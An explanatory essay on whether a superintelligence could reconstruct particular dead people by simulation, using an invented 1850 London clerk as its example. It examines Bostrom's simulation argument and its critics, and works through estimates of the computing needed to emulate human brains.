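# Could a superintelligence reconstruct past people by simulation? Computing cost, chaos, lost information and the simulation argument

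## What would count as reconstructing a past person?

For several decades, writers on artificial intelligence have proposed that a powerful enough machine could bring back particular people from the past by simulating them. Such a simulation would be a computer program that represents a person's brain and some of the world around it, and works out step by step what happens next. These writers usually have in mind a superintelligence, a system with vast computing power and far more than human cognitive ability that must still obey physical law. Heninger and Johnson (2023) use roughly this definition in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* to ask what such a system could not do. If the method worked on the dead, it might also work for predicting the living.

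The underlying idea is older than computers. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *Essay on probabilities*, imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it at one instant, and could analyse it all. Nothing would be uncertain to it, he wrote, and "the future, as the past, would be present in its eyes". Physicists now call this being Laplace's demon. Laplace took astronomy as his model. Edmond Halley had recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as one object and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and the comet rounded the Sun within weeks of his date. Tracing the same orbit backwards accounts for the comet that had frightened Europe in 1456. Laplace held that a molecule of air follows a path as certain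 as a planet's, and that the two look different only because of our ignorance. He thought the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from the demon's knowledge, and so would always need a theory of probability.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that superintelligent archaeologists would rebuild long-dead people "in near-perfect detail at any stage of their life", a passage a writer for The New Atlantis later quoted to attack it. Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, argued that future minds could replay the whole human past many times using only a tiny fraction of their energy. In 1995 he told *Wired* magazine, in an interview kept in Elon University's database of predictions, that machines would re-create us "any number of times"; the interviewer summarised the method as tracing atomic events backward. Turchin,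 in *You Only Live Twice*, proposes simulating all of humanity specifically to return the dead to life, and names the Russian thinker Nikolai Fedorov as one of the first to speak of resurrection by technology.

Moravec allowed that some of the replays would be historically accurate and others "artistically enhanced". There is a wide range between the two, and most of the confusion in the subject comes from writers not saying how accurate a reconstruction they mean.

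### Four standards and one clerk

Edward Pell, an invented example, was a clerk in a London solicitor's office in 1850. He left six letters and one census entry, which dates from census night, 30 March 1851. The householder's form, which IPUMS's *Census of Great Britain, 1851* reproduces, asked for name, relation to the head of the family, marital condition, sex, age, occupation, place of birth, and whether the person was blind or deaf and dumb. Clerks in solicitors' offices had to specify what sort of clerk they were. The occupier of the house filled in the form, so Pell's landlady may have written his entry.

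The least demanding standard is a believable simulation, in which the inhabitants notice nothing wrong, though their world need not match any real history. Bostrom (2003) uses this standard in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, requiring only that simulated humans who interact with their surroundings in normal ways don't notice irregularities. If one of them does, the operator can edit his brain, or go back a few seconds and try again. In such a simulation, Edward Pell walks to work through what he takes to be London. St Paul's might stand on the wrong bank of the Thames, but he will find nothing odd as long as everyone in the simulation remembers it there. The simulation may also get everything about the real Pell wrong, in which case the simulated man is Pell in name only.

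A typical simulation matches the statistics of a real period but not any particular people who lived in it. Its makers would base Pell's wages, lodgings, diet and turns of phrase on those of London clerks in general. They could draw on a dataset that, according to the *I-CeM guide*, combines the British census returns from 1851 to 1911. In a 2011 interview for Scientific American's *Too Hard For Science?*, Bostrom described wanting to use this kind of simulation to rerun human history many times, from slightly different beginnings, and learn which large patterns recur. He thought this might require simulating every neuron in every brain, but not every molecule, because the goal was not to replicate one particular run.

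The typical Pell matches the real one in whatever clerks had in common, but his sister's name and what he wrote to her are wrong, except by luck. If the real Pell was eccentric, he may have been less typical than the simulated one. It is hard for one simulated clerk to fail the standard of typicality, but a population can fail it, for instance if half of ten thousand simulated young clerks are widowers.

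Language models can already roughly imitate the typical writing of a past period. Hayk Grigorian, a student in Pennsylvania, trained one on 90 gigabytes of writing published in London between 1800 and 1875, according to Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*. Given the start of a sentence about 1834, it continued with street protests and Lord Palmerston, though its output is often incoherent. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a larger model trained only on text from before 1931 and describes it as a way to simulate talking to someone from the past, though the model doesn't simulate any particular person. Even the general style of a period comes mostly from people whose work was published, since a clerk who wrote only private letters, for example, would not appear in Grigorian's training data.

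A record-matching reconstruction is the first kind that depends on the real man. The simulated person or history must agree with every surviving record, while its makers infer or invent the rest. In *Resurrection through simulation* (2012), Jacob Cannell proposes running a simulation forward over some stretch of history and constraining it to match all the recovered evidence. In Turchin's example, Homer must write the *Iliad*. Our Pell must write his six letters, word for word and on the right days, and sleep in the right house on census night.

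Many different men could do that. Suppose he wrote to his mother that he was well and had money saved. A reconstruction who was in debt and lying to her would send the same letter as one who was telling the truth. An essay in The New Atlantis makes this point against Moravec: the record of a life consists mostly of external facts, and a person's messages show only what he wanted their readers to see. Turchin concedes that we may never learn whether Tsar Alexander I took part in the plot to kill his father, even though tsars' lives are much better documented than clerks' lives.

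Records can also be wrong. National Records of Scotland's *1851 census*, a guide to the Scottish returns, advises caution about the ages in them. If Pell was 29 and his landlady put down 27, a simulation that makes him 27 repeats her mistake. A better one makes him 29 and has her write 27. So the simulation has to include the landlady and reproduce how she made the record, as well as its content.

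An exact reconstruction is a simulated person whose states match the original's in every detail that determined what the original thought and did. Other details may differ. The exact Pell has the debt if the real Pell had it. He also has the tune that was in the real Pell's head one day in 1850, even though nobody wrote it down and Pell himself soon forgot it. An exact Pell would write the six letters too, so an outside observer could not tell him from the best of the record-matching Pells. Someone could conceivably produce him by accident and never know it.

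Cannell treats success as a matter of degree, arguing that if recreating a specific person is worth something, then so is recreating a roughly similar one, "and the closer the better". This is a reasonable view about value, but it makes it easy to mistake a close copy for the same man. Whether even an exact copy would be Edward Pell, or only someone just like him, is a separate question about personal identity, which Cannell's readers argued over at length without agreeing.

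### Scope, granularity and the units of cost

Bostrom writes that the cost of simulating an environment depends on its "scope and granularity". Scope is the size of the modelled region, such as one brain, a room, the Earth or the visible universe. Granularity is the smallest detail that the model represents, which might be behaviour, neurons, molecules or quantum states. The two can vary independently. A model of Pell's brain down to the molecule has small scope and fine granularity, while a model of the whole British economy that represents each person as a line in a ledger has large scope and coarse granularity.

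If the model covers only Pell's room, the operator must supply the outside inputs, meaning everything that reaches the room from beyond it, such as daylight, street noise, the cold, the landlady's voice and the post. The operator can make these up if the simulated Pell only has to be believable, but an exact Pell requires the inputs that the real Pell received.

How finely to simulate the brain raises a similar problem. Bostrom expects that a simulated mind could need less computation than a biological one, because the brain probably carries a good deal of microscopic redundancy to compensate for noisy components. That is a fair point if the aim is to produce a mind, but if noise in a few cells ever tipped one of Pell's decisions, a simulation without that noise would produce a different person.

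Engineers measure the size of a description in bits. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and each further bit doubles the number of possibilities one can tell apart. Twenty-two bits are enough to single out any one of the two and a half million or so inhabitants of Pell's London, but describing him takes far more. Six letters of 300 words come to perhaps 10,000 characters, or 80,000 bits at the usual eight bits a character, and the census line adds under a thousand. Moravec guessed in 1992 that a human brain would need somewhat less than 10¹⁵ bits (a one followed by fifteen zeros), or about 125 terabytes. Including the body and its immediate surroundings raised his figure a thousandfold, to 10¹⁸. The letters therefore hold something like a ten-billionth of the brain's total. This overstates the gap, since much of that total describes what all human brains share and could be filled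 in from other people, but the rest can't be recovered from the letters.

A computer's speed is the number of operations, or instructions, it performs per second, where each is a single elementary step such as adding two numbers. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, estimates the speed needed to match a brain. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain, each refreshed ten times a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions to produce the equivalent of one. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions per second, about the power of a Cray 2, the fastest commercial supercomputer of the time. The whole brain has some 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the volume, so Moravec multiplies by a compromise factor of 10,000 to get 10 trillion (10¹³) instructions per second. A person doing one sum a second with a pencil, without stopping, would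 take over 300,000 years to do 10 trillion. A good graphics card now does more arithmetic than that per second, though the estimates that Bostrom cites are ten to ten thousand times higher than Moravec's.

At Moravec's rate, simulating sixty years of Pell's life would take about 2 × 10²² operations in total. The time needed would depend on the computer's speed.

### Three tasks

The same program might be used to give simulated people an experience, to predict what a living person will do, or to retrodict a dead person, which means inferring their past states from present evidence. Moravec (1998), in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, draws a similar distinction between simulations of weather or aircraft flight, which people run to get answers, and simulations that contain their own observers. Simulations run for answers are useful only if someone outside can read the result, but simulated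 observers would have their lives even if nobody outside saw them, whatever form the simulation took.

Simulating realistic weather is a different task from working out the weather on a particular day. Heninger and Johnson note that forecasts become useless after about ten days, when they do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. Yet for simpler chaotic systems, it is fairly easy to generate the right general kind of behaviour. So a simulator could give Pell a convincing English April without being able to determine whether it will rain in London three weeks from now, or whether it rained on his street on an afternoon in 1850 that no diarist recorded.

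Vastola (2020) observes in *Can Brazilian butterfly flaps destroy the universe?* that a forecast is worthless if it takes longer to compute than the event takes to arrive. Retrodiction has no such deadline, and it can use known outcomes to rule out wrong simulations. A simulator can discard every run in which Pell fails to write the letter of 9 June, but no one can yet discard the wrong futures of a living clerk. However, researchers can question the living clerk, watch him or scan his brain, and check their forecast against what he does tomorrow. They can gather no new evidence about Pell except from any traces not yet discovered.

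Cannell relies on the difference when he answers critics who say that we cannot even forecast the weather. He replies that simulating the past is not forecasting, because we already know something of the past state and can fill in likely paths through it. This works as a defence of record-matching but is much weaker as a defence of exactness, because a likely path need not be the one Pell took. Cannell also claims that constrained simulation would converge quickly on perfect accuracy, but he gives no calculation.

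A model can also predict a person well without having an inner life. A landlady who knows that her lodger leaves at twenty past eight can predict his departure from that timetable, which has no experiences and includes no model of his brain. A simulation detailed enough to have experiences might still predict a real person poorly.

Laplace's intelligence had complete data and unlimited powers of analysis, but a real one could fall short in three ways. The computation might need more operations than any physical machine can perform. The information might no longer exist. The person and his surroundings might also be chaotic, meaning that they follow deterministic laws but small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so a simulation that starts out nearly correct goes wrong. Chaos makes small gaps in the information matter more, but removing any one of these obstacles would leave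 the other two in place. An unlimited computer would not restore a burnt letter. A comet moves regularly enough to forecast decades ahead, but Halley could not have used that regularity if nobody had recorded the comet's positions. A perfect scan of Pell's brain, if one existed, would still need a machine able to run it.

The obstacles also affect the four standards unequally. The difficulty of a believable simulation lies almost entirely in computing power, because it doesn't have to match an original or recover lost facts. An exact simulation also faces the problems of chaos and lost information. Bostrom writes of later generations simulating "their forebears or ... people like their forebears", but simulating their actual forebears would be much harder.

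## What does the simulation argument claim, and does it need accurate reconstructions?

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations at our level of technology survive to become far more advanced, almost none of the advanced ones care to simulate people like their ancestors, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is living in a simulation. Philosophers call this the simulation argument. The simulation hypothesis is the separate claim that we are simulated. *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (Bostrom, 2025) notes that a reader can accept the argument and reject the hypothesis. Bostrom gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability" and generally declines to name a figure.

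### From computing power to a fraction

The argument assumes what Bostrom calls substrate-independence, the idea that consciousness depends on the right structure of computation and that brain tissue is only one of the materials that can carry it. He needs only a modest version, in which a computer would have experiences if it reproduced the processes of a human brain in enough detail, perhaps down to each synapse (a junction between nerve cells). He doesn't need the stronger claim that any program which behaves like a person is conscious. He takes the modest version as given, and if it is false, there are no simulated people to count.

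The next premise is that a posthuman civilisation, which Bostrom defines as one with most of the technology that physical law permits, would have enough computing power to simulate the entire mental history of humankind. He estimates that one planet-sized computer could run such an ancestor-simulation using less than a millionth of its capacity for one second.

The rest is counting. Let f_P be the fraction of human-level civilisations that reach the posthuman stage, and f_I the fraction of posthuman civilisations that want to run ancestor-simulations and have the means. Let N_I be the average number of simulations that each interested civilisation runs. For every real history there are then, on average, f_P × f_I × N_I simulated ones. Bostrom assumes that a simulated history holds as many people on average as a real one, so the number of people cancels out, and the fraction of all people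 with human-type experiences who live in simulations is

f_sim = f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + 1)

The 1 in the denominator stands for the real history.

Suppose one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman, one in a hundred of those is interested in simulating its ancestors, and each interested one runs a million simulations. That gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100 simulated histories for each real one, so f_sim is 100/101, or about 0.99. If each runs only a thousand simulations, there is one simulated history for every ten real ones, so f_sim is 1/11, or about 0.09, and most people are real.

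The computing each simulation needs matters to the argument because a civilisation with a fixed amount of computing can run only a thousandth as many simulations if each needs a thousand times more. This accounts for the whole difference between the two cases. Bostrom thinks N_I would be far larger than a million. If it were a trillion, f_sim could be as low as a half only if f_P × f_I were a trillionth or less, so at least one of those two fractions would have to be one in a million or smaller. The three alternatives are therefore that f_P is close to zero, f_I is close to zero, or f_sim is close to one.

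The first alternative could be true even if we don't die out soon. Humanity could stay near its present level for a long time, or its technology could collapse and leave small societies living on indefinitely. The second requires remarkable agreement among advanced civilisations. If most of their members thought ancestor-simulations were cruel, the civilisations would also need to enforce a ban, because a few rich dissenters could otherwise run them. Or their members might all lose the desire to run them, perhaps because the simulations would teach them nothing and they had easier ways of enjoying themselves. In 2003 Bostrom suggested spreading one's confidence roughly evenly over the three alternatives.

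### From a fraction to a belief about yourself

Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle to get from the fraction of people who are simulated to how confident you should be that you are one of them. Suppose you know that a fraction x of people with human-type experiences are simulated, and you have no information suggesting that your own experiences are likelier to belong to one group than the other. Under this principle, your confidence that you are simulated should be x. If 99 per cent of these people are simulated, you should be 99 per cent confident that you are.

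He compares this to a stretch of DNA that has no visible effects. If you know that 60 per cent of people carry it, and you have never had a test, you should be 60 per cent confident that you carry it. This holds even though the carriers have different lives and thoughts, provided the differences have nothing to do with the DNA. He also argues that if almost everyone is simulated and everyone bets on being simulated, almost everyone wins. He gives the same answer to the suggestion that we may be the early generation living before anyone has built the simulations. We may be, but if everybody in all the simulations reasoned that way, nearly all of them would be wrong.

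### Why a wrong Edward Pell counts as much as the right one

The formula doesn't measure accuracy. Its numerator counts people with human-type experiences, whether or not they correspond to anyone who ever lived. A simulated Edward Pell with an invented sister and the wrong lodgings adds as much to the total as an exact one. The simulation argument is therefore unaffected if physics makes exact reconstruction impossible. The believable standard is enough, provided that the simulated people are conscious. Less accurate histories that need less computing would even help the argument, since a civilisation could run more of them.

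The argument does need simulated people who are roughly of our kind, in a world roughly like ours, which is closer to the typical standard than to record-matching. Bostrom says he concentrated on ancestor-simulations because the reasoning is more solid there. It is less clear that you should be indifferent about whether you are a human or some very different kind of observer, because you can see which you are.

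Accuracy could also matter to the argument, depending on why civilisations run simulations. Turchin proposes running ancestor-simulations to bring back particular dead people. If that were the only motive, learning that it could not be done would lower f_I. But a civilisation might also run simulations for entertainment or to study how societies develop, and it would not need the real Pell for either purpose.

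The argument would face a more serious problem if simulating a conscious person took vastly more computing than Bostrom supposes. N_I would then fall, as in the second worked case, and all three alternatives could be false. A lack of interest in running simulations would instead make the second alternative true. The argument would still be sound, but we would lose the reason to think we are simulated.

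In *The simulation argument reconsidered*, Harris places unsimulated civilisations at level 0, the people they simulate at level 1, and so on. According to *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom's website on the subject, the objection draws on Preston Greene's claim that a civilisation that creates simulations risks being switched off by its own simulators. If advanced civilisations took that risk seriously, they would have a prudential reason not to create simulations, which would support the second alternative. An unsimulated civilisation would face no such danger but might not know that it was unsimulated.

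A simulator might save computing by simulating one conscious person and filling the rest of the world with what Bostrom calls shadow-people, figures just detailed enough to fool that person. He calls this kind of simulation a me-simulation. An ancestor-simulation contains everyone who has lived, about 100 billion people, so most simulated people would live in me-simulations only if there were about 100 billion of them for every ancestor-simulation. Running that many might take at least as much computing as the ancestor-simulation. If simulating brains takes most of the computing, as Bostrom believes, 100 billion brains need as much separately as together, and each me-simulation also needs its own scenery and shadow-people. He adds that nobody knows how much less computing a shadow-person would need than a conscious person, or whether something could behave exactly like a human without being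 conscious.

### Are you a fair sample?

In *Are You a Sim?* (2003), Brian Weatherson raised an early objection to the indifference principle, asking what general rule could support it. The rule can't be that your confidence in having any feature should equal the fraction of people who have it, because you may know that few people like spaghetti westerns and still be sure that you do. He uses an odd invented category to show that limiting the rule to features you are unsure about doesn't help either.

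Weatherson's example is a perfectly rational woman called Rat, who stubbed her toe last night while listening to bootleg recordings, watching baseball, drinking beer, rocking in her chair and thinking about Bostrom's argument. Almost nobody else has had that evening. He defines a "suman" as either a human who has had it or a simulated person who hasn't. If more than nine-tenths of people are simulated, more than 85 per cent are sumans. Rat doesn't know whether she is simulated, so she doesn't know whether she is a suman. If she applies the rule to both questions, she must be over 90 per cent confident she is simulated and over 85 per cent confident she is a suman, which makes her at least 75 per cent confident she is both. But Rat knows she isn't both, because she had that evening and simulated sumans by definition didn't.

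Weatherson argues that Bostrom has to prove that the evening has no bearing on whether Rat is simulated, even if it bears on whether she is a suman. Having no reason to think that an experience is likelier for humans than for simulated people is not a reason to think it equally likely for both. He adds that evidence may consist of more than experiences. If Rat's evidence includes the fact that light is striking her eyes, then no simulated person can share it, because simulated people have no eyes. He concludes that she could know that most people are simulated and still be confident that she is human, without being irrational.

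Bostrom (2005) answered him in *The simulation argument*. According to *Simulation Expectation* (Thomas, 2024), Bostrom replied to the point about eyes that "illusions are ubiquitous" in a world where most people are simulated, so nobody who knows this can take such perceptions at face value. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that people in a rich enough simulation do have eyes, because in their language the word refers to whatever they see with. On his view, having eyes is therefore not evidence for or against being simulated.

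These replies deal fairly well with the example of the eyes. But the suman example still shows that indifference isn't a rule of logic and depends on a judgement about which lives simulators would create. It is easy to defend the judgement that they wouldn't favour people who have stubbed a toe, but harder to defend the same judgement about famous people. Bostrom suggests that simulators might take more interest in outstanding figures than in ordinary people, which would give someone like Elon Musk an extra reason to suspect he is simulated. An obscure clerk would have less reason, although he could be part of a simulation that somebody ran because they were interested in Queen Victoria.

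A more radical objection rejects the argument's reliance on counting. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) breaks the case for being simulated into five premises, the last of which is that if simulated beings greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, you are probably simulated. Its theory starts from a person's state, as experienced from within, and concerns what that state is likely to experience next. On this theory, starting a simulation creates a new physical representation of the state, not the state itself. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024), which presents the same theory, says that the number of such representations does not by itself determine what to expect. It also says that switching off a simulation would not generally end its inhabitants' experience from their own point of view, a consequence it calls counterintuitive and dependent on the theory. This objection to the simulation argument therefore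 requires accepting substantial metaphysical assumptions.

### Can someone in a simulation know what computers can do?

Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, finds a tension between two stages of the argument. Bostrom relies on physics to show that future computers could run vast numbers of simulations, so he needs our scientific evidence to be good. Yet the indifference principle applies only if our evidence doesn't tell us whether we are simulated, in which case that evidence can't establish that we have flesh-and-blood hands. Birch thinks we know at least as much about our hands as about the limits of computation. He uses the term "selective scepticism" for trusting the physics while doubting that we have such hands.

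In his 2025 reply, Bostrom argues that if we are not in a simulation, our evidence about computing is reliable and the argument holds. If we are in one, he says, the world outside evidently permits simulations and the third alternative is true. But one simulation does not show that most people are simulated. In Birch's example, the simulators might need a computer the size of a galaxy to simulate a single person, and almost everybody might be real. We also could not infer their minimum computing power from the machines we see, since they would only need to give one observer the impression that powerful machines exist.

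We can then say only that either we are simulated or one of the three alternatives holds. Birch argues that indifference gives no guidance here. Suppose, in a variant of the DNA case, someone tells you that 60 per cent of people carry the sequence, but that only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. It's no longer obvious that you should be 60 per cent confident that you carry it.

Thomas offers a version designed to avoid this difficulty. It uses the evidence about computing only under the assumption that you are not simulated, in which case the evidence is trustworthy. It also doesn't require simulations to be likely. Suppose that, if you are real, there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody ever simulates people like you and a 10 per cent chance that there are 100 simulated people for each real one. The expected number of simulated people per real person is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100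 = 10.

We can give a weight of 1 to your being real in a world with simulations. Your being real in a world without them is nine times as likely, so it gets 9. In a world with simulations, you are 100 times as likely to be simulated as real, so your being simulated there gets 100. The odds that you are simulated are then 100 to 10, or ten to one, and any other ways of being simulated only raise them. Thomas proves that, in general, the odds are at least as high as the expected ratio calculated on the supposition that you are real.

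The proof still needs indifference and a group of people defined broadly enough to include many simulated members but narrowly enough to capture nearly all your relevant evidence. Thomas provisionally chooses people living on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth. One difficulty he sees is that we seem to know that our universe is vast and mostly lifeless, while most simulated universes would only look that way. Actually knowing this would be evidence that we are real, but knowing only how the universe looks would not. Thomas tentatively favours the view that we know only how it looks, or at least that it may be reasonable to doubt what we think we know.

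### One half, or ten to one?

In *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020), the astronomer David Kipping responds to claims like Musk's that the odds against our being in base reality are a billion to one. He merges Bostrom's first two alternatives into one hypothesis, that nobody ever runs such simulations, and weighs it against the hypothesis that somebody does. With no evidence favouring either, he gives each a probability of one half. If nobody runs simulations, we are certainly real. If somebody runs N of them, the chance that ours is the one real world is 1/(N + 1). The total probability that we are real is therefore 1/2 + 1/(2(N + 1)), which is always above one half, though only slightly when N is large.

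This refutes the billion-to-one claim, which Bostrom never made. Dividing the probability equally among Bostrom's three alternatives gives about a one-third chance that we are simulated. Kipping gets nearly one half mostly because he divides the possibilities into two. He concedes that even odds may be too generous to the simulation hypothesis, because it is the more complicated of the two.

The same mathematics fits both Kipping's and Thomas's arguments, although they seem to disagree. On Kipping's figures, with a million simulations, someone who learned that they were real should put the chance that anyone ever runs simulations at about one in a million. Thomas starts by asking what we should think about simulations if we are real, and most people would give a much higher number. Bostrom accepts a result like Kipping's, writing that unless we are simulated ourselves, our descendants will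 almost certainly never run an ancestor-simulation. Kipping and Thomas differ over whether to hold on to one's overall doubt that simulations exist or to one's ordinary forecast of what a real humanity might build.

The choice also affects what we should conclude if humanity started running such simulations. Kipping calculates that the probability that we are real would fall nearly to zero. Thomas argues that the discovery need not make us less likely to be real, because most simulated worlds probably contain no simulations of their own. If a real world ran 100 simulations, and each of those ran 100 more that ran none, 99 per cent of all worlds would contain no simulations. Someone certain that this arrangement existed would start with odds of 10,100 to one in favour of being simulated, and finding simulations in their own world would cut those odds to 100 to one. Someone who began with Kipping's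 even chance that there were no simulations anywhere would see the odds rise from about even to the same 100 to one.

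## How much computing would it take to simulate a person, or everyone who has lived?

The simulation argument relies on an estimate of how much computing it takes to simulate a person, which nobody can yet check. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap for copying brains into software, lists published estimates for the human brain that range from about 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations per second. They differ mostly because researchers disagree about how detailed a model of the brain must be. The highest estimate comes from treating each protein unit in a neuron's internal scaffolding as a switch that can flip every nanosecond.

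### Scaling up a retina and counting synapses

In the late 1980s, Moravec used the retina to estimate 10¹³ operations per second for the whole brain, a compromise between scaling by number of neurons and scaling by volume. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998), he scaled by volume alone, which raised the estimate tenfold to 10¹⁴. He explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he made the change because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The new figure is the lowest that Bostrom uses.

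Divided among 100 billion neurons, 10¹⁴ operations per second is 1,000 per neuron. Moravec admits that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. He assumes efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Such a program might do everything that brains in general do but omit the connections that made one person different from another.

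Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, objects that Moravec's figure covers only the detection of edges and motion, while the retina also anticipates movement and adapts to changes in lighting, among other things. Neural networks that predict the retina's output seem to need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second, and scaling them up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith puts little weight on these numbers, partly because the networks may do far more arithmetic than the task requires.

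The main alternative is to count the signals neurons send across synapses. Bostrom's higher estimate, as Sandberg and Bostrom set it out, assumes 100 billion neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second per synapse, and 5 bits per signal. Multiplying these gives 2.5 × 10¹⁷, or roughly 10¹⁷. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom gives a range of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷. He grants that the brain's chemistry affects thought, but if it does so only by changing which signals pass through the synapses, a simulation can work at the level of synapses.

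Carlsmith does a similar calculation with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, but he thinks an average neuron fires only 0.1 to 1 times per second. Synapses then receive about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals in total each second. He allows 1 to 100 operations per signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thinks this would probably cover learning too, though he is less sure of that. Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from the firing rate. At Carlsmith's rates, Bostrom's calculation would give 2.5 × 10¹⁴ to 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

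Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough for a machine with the right software to perform any cognitive task as well as a human brain does. He gives less than a 10 per cent chance that this would take more than 10²¹. He compares his approach to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out whether you have enough to build another. The new bridge doesn't have to look like the old one. Similarly, such a machine could do Edward Pell's work in the solicitor's office as well as Pell did without having any of his memories.

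### One life

Bostrom assumes a life of 50 years and a year of 30 million seconds, or 1.5 billion seconds in total. If simulating a person takes 10¹⁴ operations per second, a whole life takes 1.5 × 10²³ operations. At 10¹⁷ per second, it takes 1.5 × 10²⁶. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which Carlsmith says cost about a billion dollars and performs about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, could run the smaller simulation in a little over four days and the larger in about twelve years. These times assume that the program exists and that the machine has enough memory to run it.

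AI companies already use this much computing to train a single model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks such figures, estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. This was one of the largest published estimates for any model at the time. That many operations would be enough for about three lives at Bostrom's highest rate, or over 3,000 at his lowest.

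The comparison is loose because the operations being counted are of different kinds. Training consists mostly of multiplying and adding numbers at low precision. Moravec counts computer instructions, and Bostrom counts something closer to bits passing through synapses, each of which might take a computer one arithmetic step or many. Training is also a search for the right software, whereas estimates for simulating a life assume that the software already exists.

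The work also divides up differently. A company can train a model on thousands of chips that process different pieces of text at once. A simulator can split Pell's brain between chips, but can't run his thirties at the same time as his twenties, because his thirties start from wherever his twenties end. The chips have to exchange signals at every step, so a machine that does arithmetic fast enough might still communicate too slowly. It might also have too little memory. In the full version of his report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith describes a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich, who didn't have the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the strengths of its synapses, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step.

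### Everyone who has lived

For Bostrom's 100 billion people, the total is 1.5 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations. His footnote listing these factors gives 10³³ to 10³⁶, about fifteen times too low. The multiplication error dates from his 2001 draft, which also counted only 3 million seconds in a year and gave 10³² to 10³⁵. He corrected the seconds in the published version and raised the total tenfold, but didn't notice the multiplication error.

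This makes no difference to Bostrom's conclusion, because the computer he has in mind is so powerful. He cites a working manuscript by Robert Bradbury, who roughly estimated that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second. It would take fifteen millionths of a second to perform 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations, so Bostrom's claim of less than one millionth is, strictly speaking, wrong at his highest rate. But the computer could still run about 67,000 complete human histories every second, or two trillion in a year.

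Nobody has built anything like Bradbury's computer, although Bostrom says the estimate assumes only designs engineers already understand in principle. The known physical limit is far higher. Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second on about 10³¹ bits. Approaching that limit might require quantum computers, or computers made of plasma or nuclear matter, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on getting that close.

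### What if synapses are not detailed enough?

Bostrom's margin is large enough to cover a fifteenfold error, but simulating the brain in finer detail could increase the computing required by much more than that. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels of detail. For most levels, they multiply the number of things to track by the operations needed to update each one and the number of updates per second. The table lists six of these levels and adds the computing needed for a 50-year life and the time Bradbury's planetary computer would need to simulate all 100 billion lives.

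| What the model tracks | Operations per second for one brain | One 50-year life | 100 billion lives on the planetary computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.15 microseconds |
| Firing of individual neurons, and their synapses | 10¹⁹ | 1.5 × 10²⁸ | 1.5 milliseconds |
| Voltages and currents in each part of a neuron | 10²² | 1.5 × 10³¹ | 1.5 seconds |
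| Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10³⁴ | 25 minutes |
| Locations of protein complexes within cells | 10³⁰ | 1.5 × 10³⁹ | 5 years |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 1.5 × 10⁵² | 48 trillion years |

The second row also corrects an error in Sandberg and Bostrom, who print 10¹⁸ although their factors (10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations for each, 1,000 updates per second) multiply to 10¹⁹. In the last row, the planetary computer would need ten seconds to simulate one second of a single brain. Sandberg and Bostrom give no figure for a quantum simulation and suspect that it may be fundamentally infeasible.

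Their roadmap grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, where participants answered an informal poll on how much detail a copy of a brain would need. Most answers fell between the second and fourth rows of the table. Two participants thought that less detail might be enough, and two thought that proteins might matter, at least in the first working models. John Fiala, who proposed the list of levels, argued that a model must include individual neurons, and probably the chemistry as well, to capture what is specific to one person's brain. This is a reason to expect that simulating a particular clerk would take more computing than simulating a generic one.

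The answer depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A program can imitate an old computer by tracking its bits and ignoring the exact currents in its circuits, because small changes in current don't alter the bits. Turbulent water has no such level, because its small eddies affect the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has a level like the computer's bits somewhere above the atom, though the level might be lower than they hope if neurons behave chaotically. They write that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

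### Brain emulation in practice

Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of a nervous system, called a connectome, in only a few small animals. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports about ten connectomes of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. The connectome of a female fruit fly's brain contains about 140,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, and correcting its mistakes took 33 person-years. Another team has mapped a male fly's whole central nervous system, with about 166,000 neurons. The largest mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the whole brain. Researchers have also imaged a cubic millimetre of human brain, less than a millionth of the whole, but have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

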